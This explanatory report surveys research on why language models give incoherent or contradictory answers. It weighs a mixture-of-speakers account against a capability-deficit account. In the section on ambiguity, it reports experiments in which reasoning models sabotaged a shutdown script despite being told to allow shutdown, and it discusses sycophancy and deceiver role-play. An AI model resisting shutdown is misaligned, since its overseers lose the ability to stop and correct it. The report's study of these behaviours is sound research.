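# Do language models contradict themselves because they imitate many speakers?

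## What incoherence means and the two explanations of it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The same model can give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, it may answer in one setting that shaving makes hair grow back thicker, and in another that it does not. There are two main explanations. The first is that the model has learned to imitate the many people who wrote its training text, and they disagree with one another, so its answers resemble different writers in different settings. If so, better imitation may preserve the contradictions. The second is that the model lacks the answer, or cannot reliably retrieve it or work it out, in which case greater ability should remove the contradictions. Which explanation applies to which contradictions matters to anyone who wants to check an AI system by testing whether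 its answers are consistent.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). That is, the model takes all the tokens so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. This procedure, called sampling, normally involves chance, so the same context can produce different texts on different runs.

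Developers begin with pre-training, in which they adjust the model's parameters on a huge collection of documents so that it gives more probability to the tokens that come next. A model with only this training is a base model. How it continues a document depends on the kind of document and who seems to be writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of speeches by Barack Obama, which a model can continue well only if it has learned something about how Obama thinks and talks. The speaker is the author or character whose text the model is predicting at a given moment (some papers use "persona" or "simulacrum"). A cue is anything in the prompt, the text that a user supplies, that carries information about who is writing or asking.

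Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of this for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, with three further steps to make the assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on a similar recipe, has compact definitions of them:

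- Supervised fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, but on pairs of a prompt and a good response.
- Direct preference optimization uses two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and moves probability towards the chosen one.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the model writes an answer, a fixed program checks it, and training reinforces whatever passed.

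An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate responses and trains a second model on the ratings to supply the reward.

The line between base model and assistant is less clear than this suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage, and they call the result a base model only after this stage. A base model trained this way has already had some practice at following instructions.

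After post-training, the model still predicts text. A chat program formats the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's part. Marks and colleagues call the character in that part the Assistant and distinguish it from the model that produces its lines. Post-training makes the Assistant the default speaker in a chat, but not necessarily the only one.

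### When two answers are incompatible

A model can phrase the same advice in twenty ways without contradicting itself. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that ignores such variety: two responses to the same question are incompatible if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both". The responses may conflict in their factual claims, recommended actions, values or self-descriptions. The test refers to a hypothetical agent, so the model itself need not be sincere, or be an agent at all.

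To measure incoherence, they ask a model the same question 20 times and have another model group the responses by position. If pₖ is the share of responses in group k, the incoherence on that question is the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when every response takes the same position. The exponential of H is the effective number of positions. An even split between yes and no gives an entropy of 0.69 and an effective number of 2, while a 19-to-1 split gives an effective number of about 1.2. A model that refuses every time also scores zero, since refusing counts as one position.

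Contradictions can occur in three places. The first is within one text. Andreas quotes a passage from a GPT-3 model whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always made it for them in childhood. Contradictions can also occur between answers to an identical prompt, which resampling (asking the same thing several times) reveals, and between contexts, when something around the question changes.

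Andreas recounts an experiment by Lin and colleagues that shows contradictions between contexts. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a default prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. The models were of the GPT-3 generation, so their scores are out of date, but the experiment is still a clear example of asking the same question in different contexts. Models' values also vary with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares choices that five models made while doing different jobs, such as writing a news article or a video script, and finds that their preferences shift substantially with the job.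 It describes those preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances".

Scatter under resampling and movement between contexts can produce the same total disagreement, so Graham and colleagues measure them separately. They ask a question under three framings, 20 times each, and split the total as H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G|V), where G is the position taken and V is the framing. H(G|V) is the average spread within a single framing, and I(G;V) is the extra spread that appears only when the framings are pooled. If a model always says yes under one framing and always says no under the other two, the total is 0.64, all of it from movement between framings. If a model says yes in a third of its answers under every framing, the total is also 0.64, but all of it is scatter.

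### Ambiguity and indifference

Even a perfectly coherent agent can give conflicting answers if the question has two reasonable readings. Schlatter and colleagues gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down, but the models often sabotaged the shutdown script. This looks like self-preservation in conflict with obedience. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it treated finishing the task as its main goal. The resistance stopped once the prompt stated plainly that complying with shutdown took priority. A model that complies in one run of the original prompt and resists in another may just have interpreted an unclear instruction differently each time.

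Indifference can also look like inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose which of two nations' citizens to save, and treated the frequencies of the choices as evidence of preferences. But a model with no preference still has to name a nation, and a faint association with a country's name may decide its answer. Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question how stable such survey-style results are. Graham and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison when one was added. At least some of the apparent inconsistency probably arose because the question format forced the model to choose when it had no preference.

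Graham and colleagues therefore use short questions that are either high-stakes or have a clear-cut answer (is it fine to drive home after four beers?), and they let the model reply in its own words. If a model replies each time that a question is unclear, that counts as one position. These choices make the measure narrow. A low score shows only that a model avoids contradictions that would be hard to excuse, not that it is coherent. The mainstream assistants in their sample mostly avoided such contradictions. The researchers also have no independent test of whether a given question is unambiguous.

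### What a belief is here, and whose it is

It is not obvious that language models have beliefs, though it is natural to describe an incoherent model as having contradictory ones. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are. For most purposes, a weaker notion of belief is enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) summarizes interpretationism as the philosophical view that having beliefs means behaving in ways that can be interpreted as rational given those beliefs. Similarly, this report uses "belief" to mean a state that predicts a model's answers across many prompts, which implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

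Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this notion in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 patient records and asked 16 questions about each, including the probability of kidney disease, whether to test the patient, and whether to take a bet at stated odds. From some of the answers they inferred a single hidden number for each patient, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. They did the same with two other kinds of problem. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models did much worse. So "belief" is a useful description of at least some models. However, the 16 prompts varied the decision and not the speaker, so the result doesn't show whether the same number would predict the answers of a model playing a quack.

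That gap gives rise to a dispute over what holds the beliefs. Andreas argues that when a model is trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. Only the individual agents it models in a given context have beliefs. On this view, the model does not contradict itself when those agents disagree, just as a novelist does not contradict herself when her characters disagree. Marks and colleagues likewise think it sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant and more fraught to attribute them to the underlying model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to set aside whether they are real beliefs, and assigns them to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation.

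Not everyone accepts that the characters have beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the persisting companion in a chat as an illusion, partly because separate data centres may process successive steps of one conversation. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, not inside any one copy of the model. In their view, the character counts as real if attributing beliefs to it is the efficient way to predict how the exchange will go.

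Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on the narrower question of whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. Differences between the stretches explained roughly half of the variation in the answers. Answers given after one stretch also helped to predict those given after another, though less well. Belief in this sense seems to belong partly to the trained model and partly to the particular conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a new context changes a model's answers, it is hard to tell whether the model's belief has changed or the model is role-playing.

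### Is a contradictory model doing anything wrong?

People ought not to hold contradictory beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) examine whether any such norm applies to a language model. They distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the standards of rationality do not apply to it.

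They argue that base models belong in the same category as the toaster. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant. Unlike beliefs, a base model's internal states have the function of matching the probabilities in the training text, so a false representation that helps with this is not defective. Because the text contradicts itself, a model that learned it properly should be incoherent, and requiring coherence would mean requiring it to perform this function badly. Training for truthfulness changes the function. Once developers select a model's internal states for their contribution to true answers, truth becomes part of the standard, and two contradictory states cannot both meet it.

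The weak point in this argument is the claim that post-training aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and raters also reward helpfulness and elegance. This objection is weaker where a program checks the answer, as in mathematics, and stronger on the everyday questions where people most often disagree. Either way, the dispute is about whether the model is to blame, since two answers can be incompatible by Graham and colleagues' test whether or not the model ought to have avoided giving them.

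### Two accounts of one contradiction

The correct answer to the earlier question about shaving is no. A model might answer no when the question is an item in a dermatology quiz, yes when it appears in a forum thread where people are swapping their grandmothers' beauty tips, and no when a user types it into a chat window with no other text.

On the mixture-of-speakers account, the model predicts in each case what the likely speaker would write. The quiz writer knows some dermatology, the next person in the forum thread quite possibly believes the myth, and the Assistant has been trained to give correct answers. "Yes" is a good prediction of the forum reply, even though the model may well contain the information that the myth is false. A stronger model would use the cues about who is speaking more precisely, and might say yes in the forum even more reliably.

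On the capability-deficit account, the yes is a mistake, like a wrong sum, and the model makes it because it knows the fact only weakly. It retrieves the correct answer in the quiz, which resembles passages where that answer appeared, but fails to retrieve it in the forum and gives the more common phrase instead. A model that knew the fact firmly, or could work it out, would say no in all three places.

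Both accounts fit these three answers, and where a contradiction appears does not decide between them either. Answers that vary when the same question is resampled could come from guessing, or from each run settling on a different speaker when the question gives no cues about who is speaking. Answers that change between contexts could come from a change of speaker, or from a shaky memory that irrelevant changes in wording can disrupt. A contradiction within one text is harder for the mixture-of-speakers account to explain, because a single author is supposed to be talking, though some authors do contradict themselves. One model could also contradict itself for both reasons. Hofweber and colleagues face the same problem with models tuned for truthfulness, whose contradictions might come from faulty reasoning or from faithful learning of contradictory text. Their solution is to train a model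 from scratch on text whose degree of contradiction the experimenter controls.

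## Why a model that imitates many authors should contradict itself

On the mixture-of-speakers account, a model answers the same question differently in different contexts because it imitates the people who write in those contexts, and their answers differ. Basic probability theory makes this precise.

### The ideal predictor

Suppose a context ends with the question of whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker, and the next word is yes or no. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a confident miss costs a lot. If the true answer follows this context in a fraction p of documents, and the model gives it probability q, the average penalty is

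−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. The model cannot do better by being more truthful than the text. If 72.5% of documents continue with the true answer, a model that predicts 72.5% pays 0.59 on average, while a model that puts 99% on the truth pays 1.27.

The fraction p depends on who is writing. However one sorts the authors into groups, the rules of probability give

p(answer | context) = Σ p(speaker | context) × p(answer | speaker, context),

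where the sum runs over the groups. In words, the chance of an answer is the chance that each kind of speaker is talking, times the chance that such a speaker would give that answer, added up over all of them. A perfect predictor has to reproduce this mixture, whether or not the network contains anything like a list of authors.

Suppose that 70% of the authors who discuss shaving are informed and give the true answer 95% of the time. The other 30%, the folk authors, usually repeat the folk belief and give the true answer only 20% of the time. A prompt with no hint about the author yields 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 72.5% true answers. Now suppose the prompt includes a cue that is nine times as common in folk authors' text as in informed authors' text, perhaps a thread title about grandmothers' beauty tips. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a folk author rise ninefold, from 30:70 to 270:70, and the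 share of true answers drops to about 35%.

A weaker model might detect the same cue but treat it as only twice as common among folk authors. Its share of true answers would then stay at about 60%.

| Prompt, and how the model reads it | Odds of folk to informed author | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 30:70 | 72.5% |
| One cue, read as 2 to 1 | 60:70 | 60% |
| Two independent cues, each read as 2 to 1 | 120:70 | 48% |
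| One cue, read as 9 to 1 | 270:70 | 35% |

The two models have the same information about hair and about what each group believes, and differ only in how well they use the cue. Only the better imitator's majority answer flips from true to false, which happens once a model weighs the cue at more than 3.5 to 1. More training should push the weaker model the same way, because its average penalty on text that carries the cue is 0.78, against 0.65 for the better one.

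Something like this may have happened with TruthfulQA, the set of questions with popular wrong answers. Andreas notes that under the default prompt, the larger models in the original experiment gave wrong answers more often than the smaller ones. That fits the theory, but the larger models might have just memorized the popular answers better, with no change in how they use cues.

Better imitation also changes the form that the contradictions take. Suppose prompts come in the same proportions as the documents. If the model cannot read any cues about the author, all of its disagreement with itself appears as variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, with an entropy of 0.59 on the measure that Graham and colleagues use. If every prompt reveals the author's group and the model identifies it perfectly, the total is still 0.59, but about half of it now comes from differences between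 contexts.

### Simulators and simulacra

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) had earlier used the same formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it specifically to learn from examples. They proposed that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, which a model must infer from the first sentences to predict the rest. In their account, a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference. Their equation is the mixture formula with "concept" in place of "speaker".

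They also worked out how fast the inference goes. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. When each example provides enough evidence against the wrong concept to outweigh the error introduced by the prompt's format, r is negative and the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. The format introduces error because it strings together sentences that no real document would. By the same reasoning, a few consistent cues can identify the speaker, unless two speakers write too similarly for the cues to tell them apart.

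The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the data come from a simple statistical process, a mixture of hidden Markov models. In experiments on a small artificial dataset of this kind, Xie and colleagues found that larger networks learned better from their prompts than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss. So average prediction error is an imperfect guide to how well a model uses its context.

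Andreas applied this kind of reasoning to people. In his account, a writer with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something and puts it into words. The model is trained only on the words, and learns a smoothed version of the distribution of all the writers' text. If it writes that something is the best evidence for the sentience of rutabagas, it then has to predict what else a person with that unusual belief would say. No speaker is fixed at the start. Each sampled word adds information about who is talking, and later words have to fit it. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at a single word and continue as two people who disagree with each other but are each coherent. Andreas found this behavior in an experiment with a toy encyclopedia whose authors had incompatible beliefs.

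The best-known vocabulary for the idea comes from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted on an online forum in 2022. The simulator is the model together with its sampling procedure, and a simulacrum is a character in the resulting text. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics and simulacra to the things that obey them. When a student fails an exam, the failure is the student's, even though the student obeys the laws of physics.

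Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought this distinction into the academic literature in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, and that a base model has no authentic voice behind its characters. At every point in a conversation, the model has a distribution of characters that fit the text so far, rather than a single character chosen at the outset, as an actor would have. They call this distribution a superposition, and it narrows as the conversation goes on. They limit the argument to base models and say it is unclear how well it holds after fine-tuning, a question that Marks and colleagues take up in their persona selection model.

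Some AI safety researchers dislike this vocabulary. Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that it adds much to saying that the model predicts the next token. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, points out that "simulating a character" suggests one definite character, whereas the prediction averages over every author who might have written the passage. Shanahan and colleagues would presumably agree, since this averaging is what they mean by superposition. These objections don't affect the mixture formula, which needs only the predictor.

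### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that a model need not have settled on a character. A human player thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it until the other player guesses it. They argue that a chat model instead keeps each answer consistent with its earlier ones without ever picking an object, so several objects remain possible throughout. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers.

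*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a secret number in a cleaner version of the test. The experimenter removes all randomness from the game until the final question, then samples only the model's answer. If the number varies across samples, nothing earlier in the game had fixed it. Getting the same number every time doesn't show that the game had fixed it, though, because a model that always names 7 may just have a strong preference for 7 when asked.

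Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested the claim at a larger scale. Models hosted games of Hangman, or played patients with an undisclosed illness, for four turns. The researchers then split each conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about specific candidates that fitted the clues so far. A consistent model would confirm the secret it revealed in the first branch and deny the other candidates. When the researchers deleted the models' private reasoning after each turn, four open-weight models did this in only 2 to 26% of games. With the best method of keeping private notes between turns, the same models did it in 76 to 100% of Hangman games, though one still failed most of the illness games.

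Baldelli and colleagues also prove that the failure is unavoidable for a player that sees only the public conversation. If two secrets still fit the clues, some question has a different correct answer for each. But the player has the same information in both cases, so it must answer with the same probabilities. The proof requires the secret to vary from game to game, since a player that always chose "apple" could be consistent without remembering anything.

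These results are convincing about secrets, but the failure they show is one of memory. A person who forgot the secret word after every turn would fail in the same way, and nobody would conclude that several people were speaking. Shanahan and colleagues offer the game as an analogy for how a model's character stays undecided, and the analogy works well. But the game does not show that the speaker's identity stays undecided in an ordinary conversation.

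They also suggest using regeneration to tell three kinds of false statement apart:

- A model that is making things up will give widely different answers when someone resamples the question.
- A model that plays an honest character but has the wrong information will repeat the same mistake. Their example is a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final that names France as the champions.
- A model that plays a deceiver may be steady within one context and change its story in another. A dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

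The first of these signs is ambiguous, though, because resampling can also draw several honest speakers who disagree.

### Authors who share one world

The argument that imitation leads to contradiction has four premises: authors disagree, their answers are assertions, the context shows which authors are likely, and the model uses that information.

The obvious objection to the first is that authors all live in the same world and mostly agree about it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. Wikipedia's editors try to remove contradictions, so the rest of the web probably has more, but almost everyone gives the same answer on most simple facts. On those facts, the mixture formula gives the same answer in every context, whichever speaker the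 model is predicting. The theory therefore doesn't explain why a model would give different answers about the capital of France.

A subtler form of the objection is that a shared world makes the truth easier to learn, because people who get something right all give the same answer, while wrong answers can vary. A model might then favour the truth even when right and wrong answers are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one made by an error generator. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution the generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

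When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it scored 49%, and models with up to 3 billion parameters also scored about 50%. In a further experiment, the wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, so a model could learn to predict the error. Scores fell to 43–45% in the larger models, but Krestnikov could not tell whether they had moved towards the false answers or only become less sure of the true one.

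So the shared world pulls a model towards the truth, but only modestly, and mainly where mistakes are haphazard. A popular myth is more like the consistent rule, because everyone who believes that shaving thickens hair makes the same mistake. The comparison is imperfect. One consistent rule of a different design did lose some probability to the truth, and Krestnikov does not know why. Real myths can also conflict with other things a model has learned, such as how hair grows, and these artificial problems included no such conflicts.

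### Sentences that nobody asserts

The second premise is easy to overlook. A dermatologist's web page may include the sentence "Shaving makes hair grow back thicker" under the heading "Myths", and a multiple-choice quiz may include it as a wrong option. How often a sentence occurs in the training text is therefore a poor measure of how many authors believe it, and a model that produces the sentence may be predicting a quotation or a joke. Two quotations or jokes, like two novels, can include conflicting sentences without contradicting each other, because their writers aren't claiming that the sentences are true.

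Philosophers also dispute whether a chatbot can assert anything. An assertion is intentional speech, and it is doubtful that a language model has intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that the output could be called "quasi-assertion" and argues that a lack of intentions does not by itself prevent people from learning from it. For example, an airport announcement conveys the same information whether a person or a computer makes it.

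*Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests 12 models on Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". As speakers, the models followed a norm that ties what one asserts to what one believes, but as listeners they did not reason from the speaker's state of mind in the same way. Their behavior as speakers makes it more reasonable to treat a model's direct answers as if they were assertions.

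The mixture account does not require real assertion. Graham and colleagues' test of incompatibility can be applied as long as the speaker in the text is answering sincerely. This is usually the case in a forum reply or a chat answer, but often not in fiction, where an apparent contradiction may not be a real one.

### Reading the author from the context

Contexts can reveal a lot about their authors. Greenblatt gave code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, the opening of a news story in which the politician John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt judged that the model was about 90% sure the story came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably could not tell which of the paper's writers was responsible, but the mixture formula also works with groups of authors, as long as the groups give different answers. Belief and style must also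 go together. If people who believe the shaving myth wrote exactly like people who don't, the model could not tell them apart and would give the same 72.5% everywhere. A bare question in a chat window has the same effect because it contains little information about who is likely to answer.

There is early evidence that models use such information. In an experiment Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. Reviewers disagree about whether products are good, so a network that predicts their text has to keep track of each reviewer's opinion. One of the network's 4,096 artificial neurons indicated whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. The network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers set that neuron to a high value and unfavourable ones when they set it to a low value. However, most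 beliefs are harder to infer from text than a reviewer's opinion of a product.

It is much more doubtful that models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the rule called the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen some results of a repeated experiment whose order does not matter, then generates more results and adds them to its context. The generated results contain no new information, so on average they should not shift its predictions. In three experiments, they found that models violated this property and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way it should. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) nevertheless extends the account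 of Xie and colleagues from toy settings to large practical models.

The worked example doesn't depend on exact Bayesian inference. Its weaker model badly misreads the cue, yet the model's answers still move in the predicted direction. The theory requires that cues about the author shift a model's answers towards what that author would say, and that this shift grows as the model gets better at prediction. Falck and colleagues' result makes the exact percentages unreliable but doesn't rule out either claim.

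A more serious problem is that a model can predict real text well and still generate bad text. Greenblatt imagines a model that at every step gives 1% probability to a special token that never occurs in real text, and that writes arbitrary nonsense once the token has appeared. This barely worsens its score on real text. But if it generates 1,000 tokens, the special token will almost certainly appear, followed by nonsense. Only a perfect predictor is immune to this. A real model generating a long text can drift into a context that no author ever produced, and a contradiction there need not come from any speaker it has learned to imitate.

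*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives a simpler counterexample, in which a language model writes reviews of nonexistent films in the names of characters known for telling the truth. A faithful simulation of such a character would say it had never heard of the film, whereas a predictor writes the review because reviews usually follow a film title and a reviewer's name. A defender of the mixture account can reply that the model is imitating a truthful reviewer in a world where the film exists. But any output can be explained this way, by inventing a speaker who would have said it. The account makes a real prediction only when something other than the answer identifies the speaker, such as a name in the prompt or a record of who wrote each training document.

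## Incoherence as a missing ability, and where the predictions differ

The capability-deficit account treats contradictions as mistakes. The strongest evidence for this account is contradictory answers about facts on which authors presumably agree, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk.

A model may make such mistakes because it fails to retrieve a stored fact, fails to detect that one of its answers rules out another, is affected by irrelevant formatting, or happens to sample a wrong token.

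### Stored facts that a model cannot retrieve

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. To test retrieval, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two went in the original direction (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two were reversed (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly most of the time.

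GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third when they had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro retrieved 85% of the stored facts from popular pages but only 63% of those from obscure ones. GPT-5 retrieved 83% of stored facts when questions were asked in the original direction and 74% when they were reversed. Yet reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce. When models wrote out some reasoning first, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed.

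The Wikipedia passage is weaker evidence because it also signals that the text comes from an encyclopedia. The reversed questions are more convincing because nothing about them suggests a less informed author. By contrast, rewording a question had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. The problem seems to depend less on the exact wording than on which part of the fact the question supplies and which part it asks for.

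The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version, but failed retrieval caused a larger share of the larger model's errors. A model that never learned a fact cannot get it right in one context and wrong in another, so some contradictions may become more common before they become rarer as models get larger.

### Answers that do not fit together

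A model can also answer two related questions without working out how one answer constrains the other. If it gives a claim a probability of 80%, it should give the negation 20%. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested rules like this on 21 models that return probabilities for questions such as whether a customer's message asks for a refund. When Feng negated a question by asking whether it was false that the answer was yes, only 7% of the pairs on average satisfied the rule to within five percentage points. The customer's message was the same in both cases, so a change of speaker is an unlikely explanation.

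These are small specialized models, and chatbots may do better. But *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) notes that large language models can also break the negation rule when asked about a claim and its negation separately. Other checks involve a chain of answers. In an example from *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), a model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal should also accept that a golden retriever is a mammal.

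### Formatting and chance

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, stray spaces and similar noise to standard test questions. On average over six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. They then split the variance in correctness into two parts, one from some questions being harder than others and one from models getting the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The second part was more than a quarter of the total in these two models and about half in most of the open-weight models. It includes run-to-run noise, because they ran each version only once. Reasoning before answering helped only slightly, reducing Claude's average loss on the most damaging changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

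Some reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that rigid answer matching often marks correct answers wrong because they are worded differently. But scoring cannot explain every case. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, turned off random sampling and measured how often a model gave its most common answer across versions of a question. Replacing words with synonyms left this figure at about 94% for factual questions, but reordering the options reduced it to 49%. The order of the options is almost no evidence of who is writing, so the drop looks like a missing ability. The effect of typos is more ambiguous, because careless writers make more of them and may also get more facts wrong.

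Answers to opinion questions were less stable than answers to factual ones (79% versus 85% across all the changes). Kamal and colleagues suggest that when no answer is correct, models may treat wording or option order as evidence about how they should respond. If so, the mixture-of-speakers account would explain part of the extra instability.

A model's behavior varies even when the prompt is identical. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models search through documents to answer 200 questions, with ten runs per question. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, though different sequences can lead to the same answer. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model took at most two sequences and 41–65% where it took four or more. Much of that gap exists because hard questions cause both errors and variation. On 5.5–10%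 of the questions, the models were consistent but wrong, and resampling alone cannot reveal those errors.

### Potemkin understanding

A model can also fail to apply a concept that it explains correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognized that its words did not rhyme. The seven models tested correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example under set constraints.

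To measure incoherence, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each of 32 concepts. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each item was an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of items on which the model's judgment conflicts with what it was asked to write, so 0 means no conflict and 1 means no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, a conflict on 32% of its items, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. Two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04.

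Those scores support the capability-deficit account, because nothing in the second query suggests a new speaker and the reasoning models had almost none of the problem. But in another test, where models graded answers to questions they had written themselves, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering. That result may be partly due to a strict grading prompt, which told models to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was correct.

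A critique titled *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects to the doubled scores and the lack of a human comparison. The doubling only makes the numbers look larger. The missing comparison matters more, because the paper claims that no human would combine answers this way, yet students do memorize definitions they cannot apply. The score also does not measure correctness, so a model that thought a haiku had lines of five, eight and five syllables could write bad haikus, approve them all and score zero. All nine models are now old, and applying the claim to current systems would require new tests.

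### When the prompt contains evidence

A third possible explanation for a changed answer is that the model learned something from the prompt. Suppose a model is 80% sure that shaving does not thicken hair, and the prompt reports that a source with a 90% record of accuracy says it does. By Bayes' rule, the odds against the myth change from 80:20 to 8:18, and the model's confidence in its original answer drops to 31%. A coherent agent would change its answer. If the source were right only 60% of the time, confidence would drop to 73% and the answer would stay the same.

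Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explains much of sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user's false beliefs. They took questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a trusted source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models were just trying to please the user.

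The same tendency has benefits. In a comparison that also included questions the models had initially got wrong, Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a more credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet.

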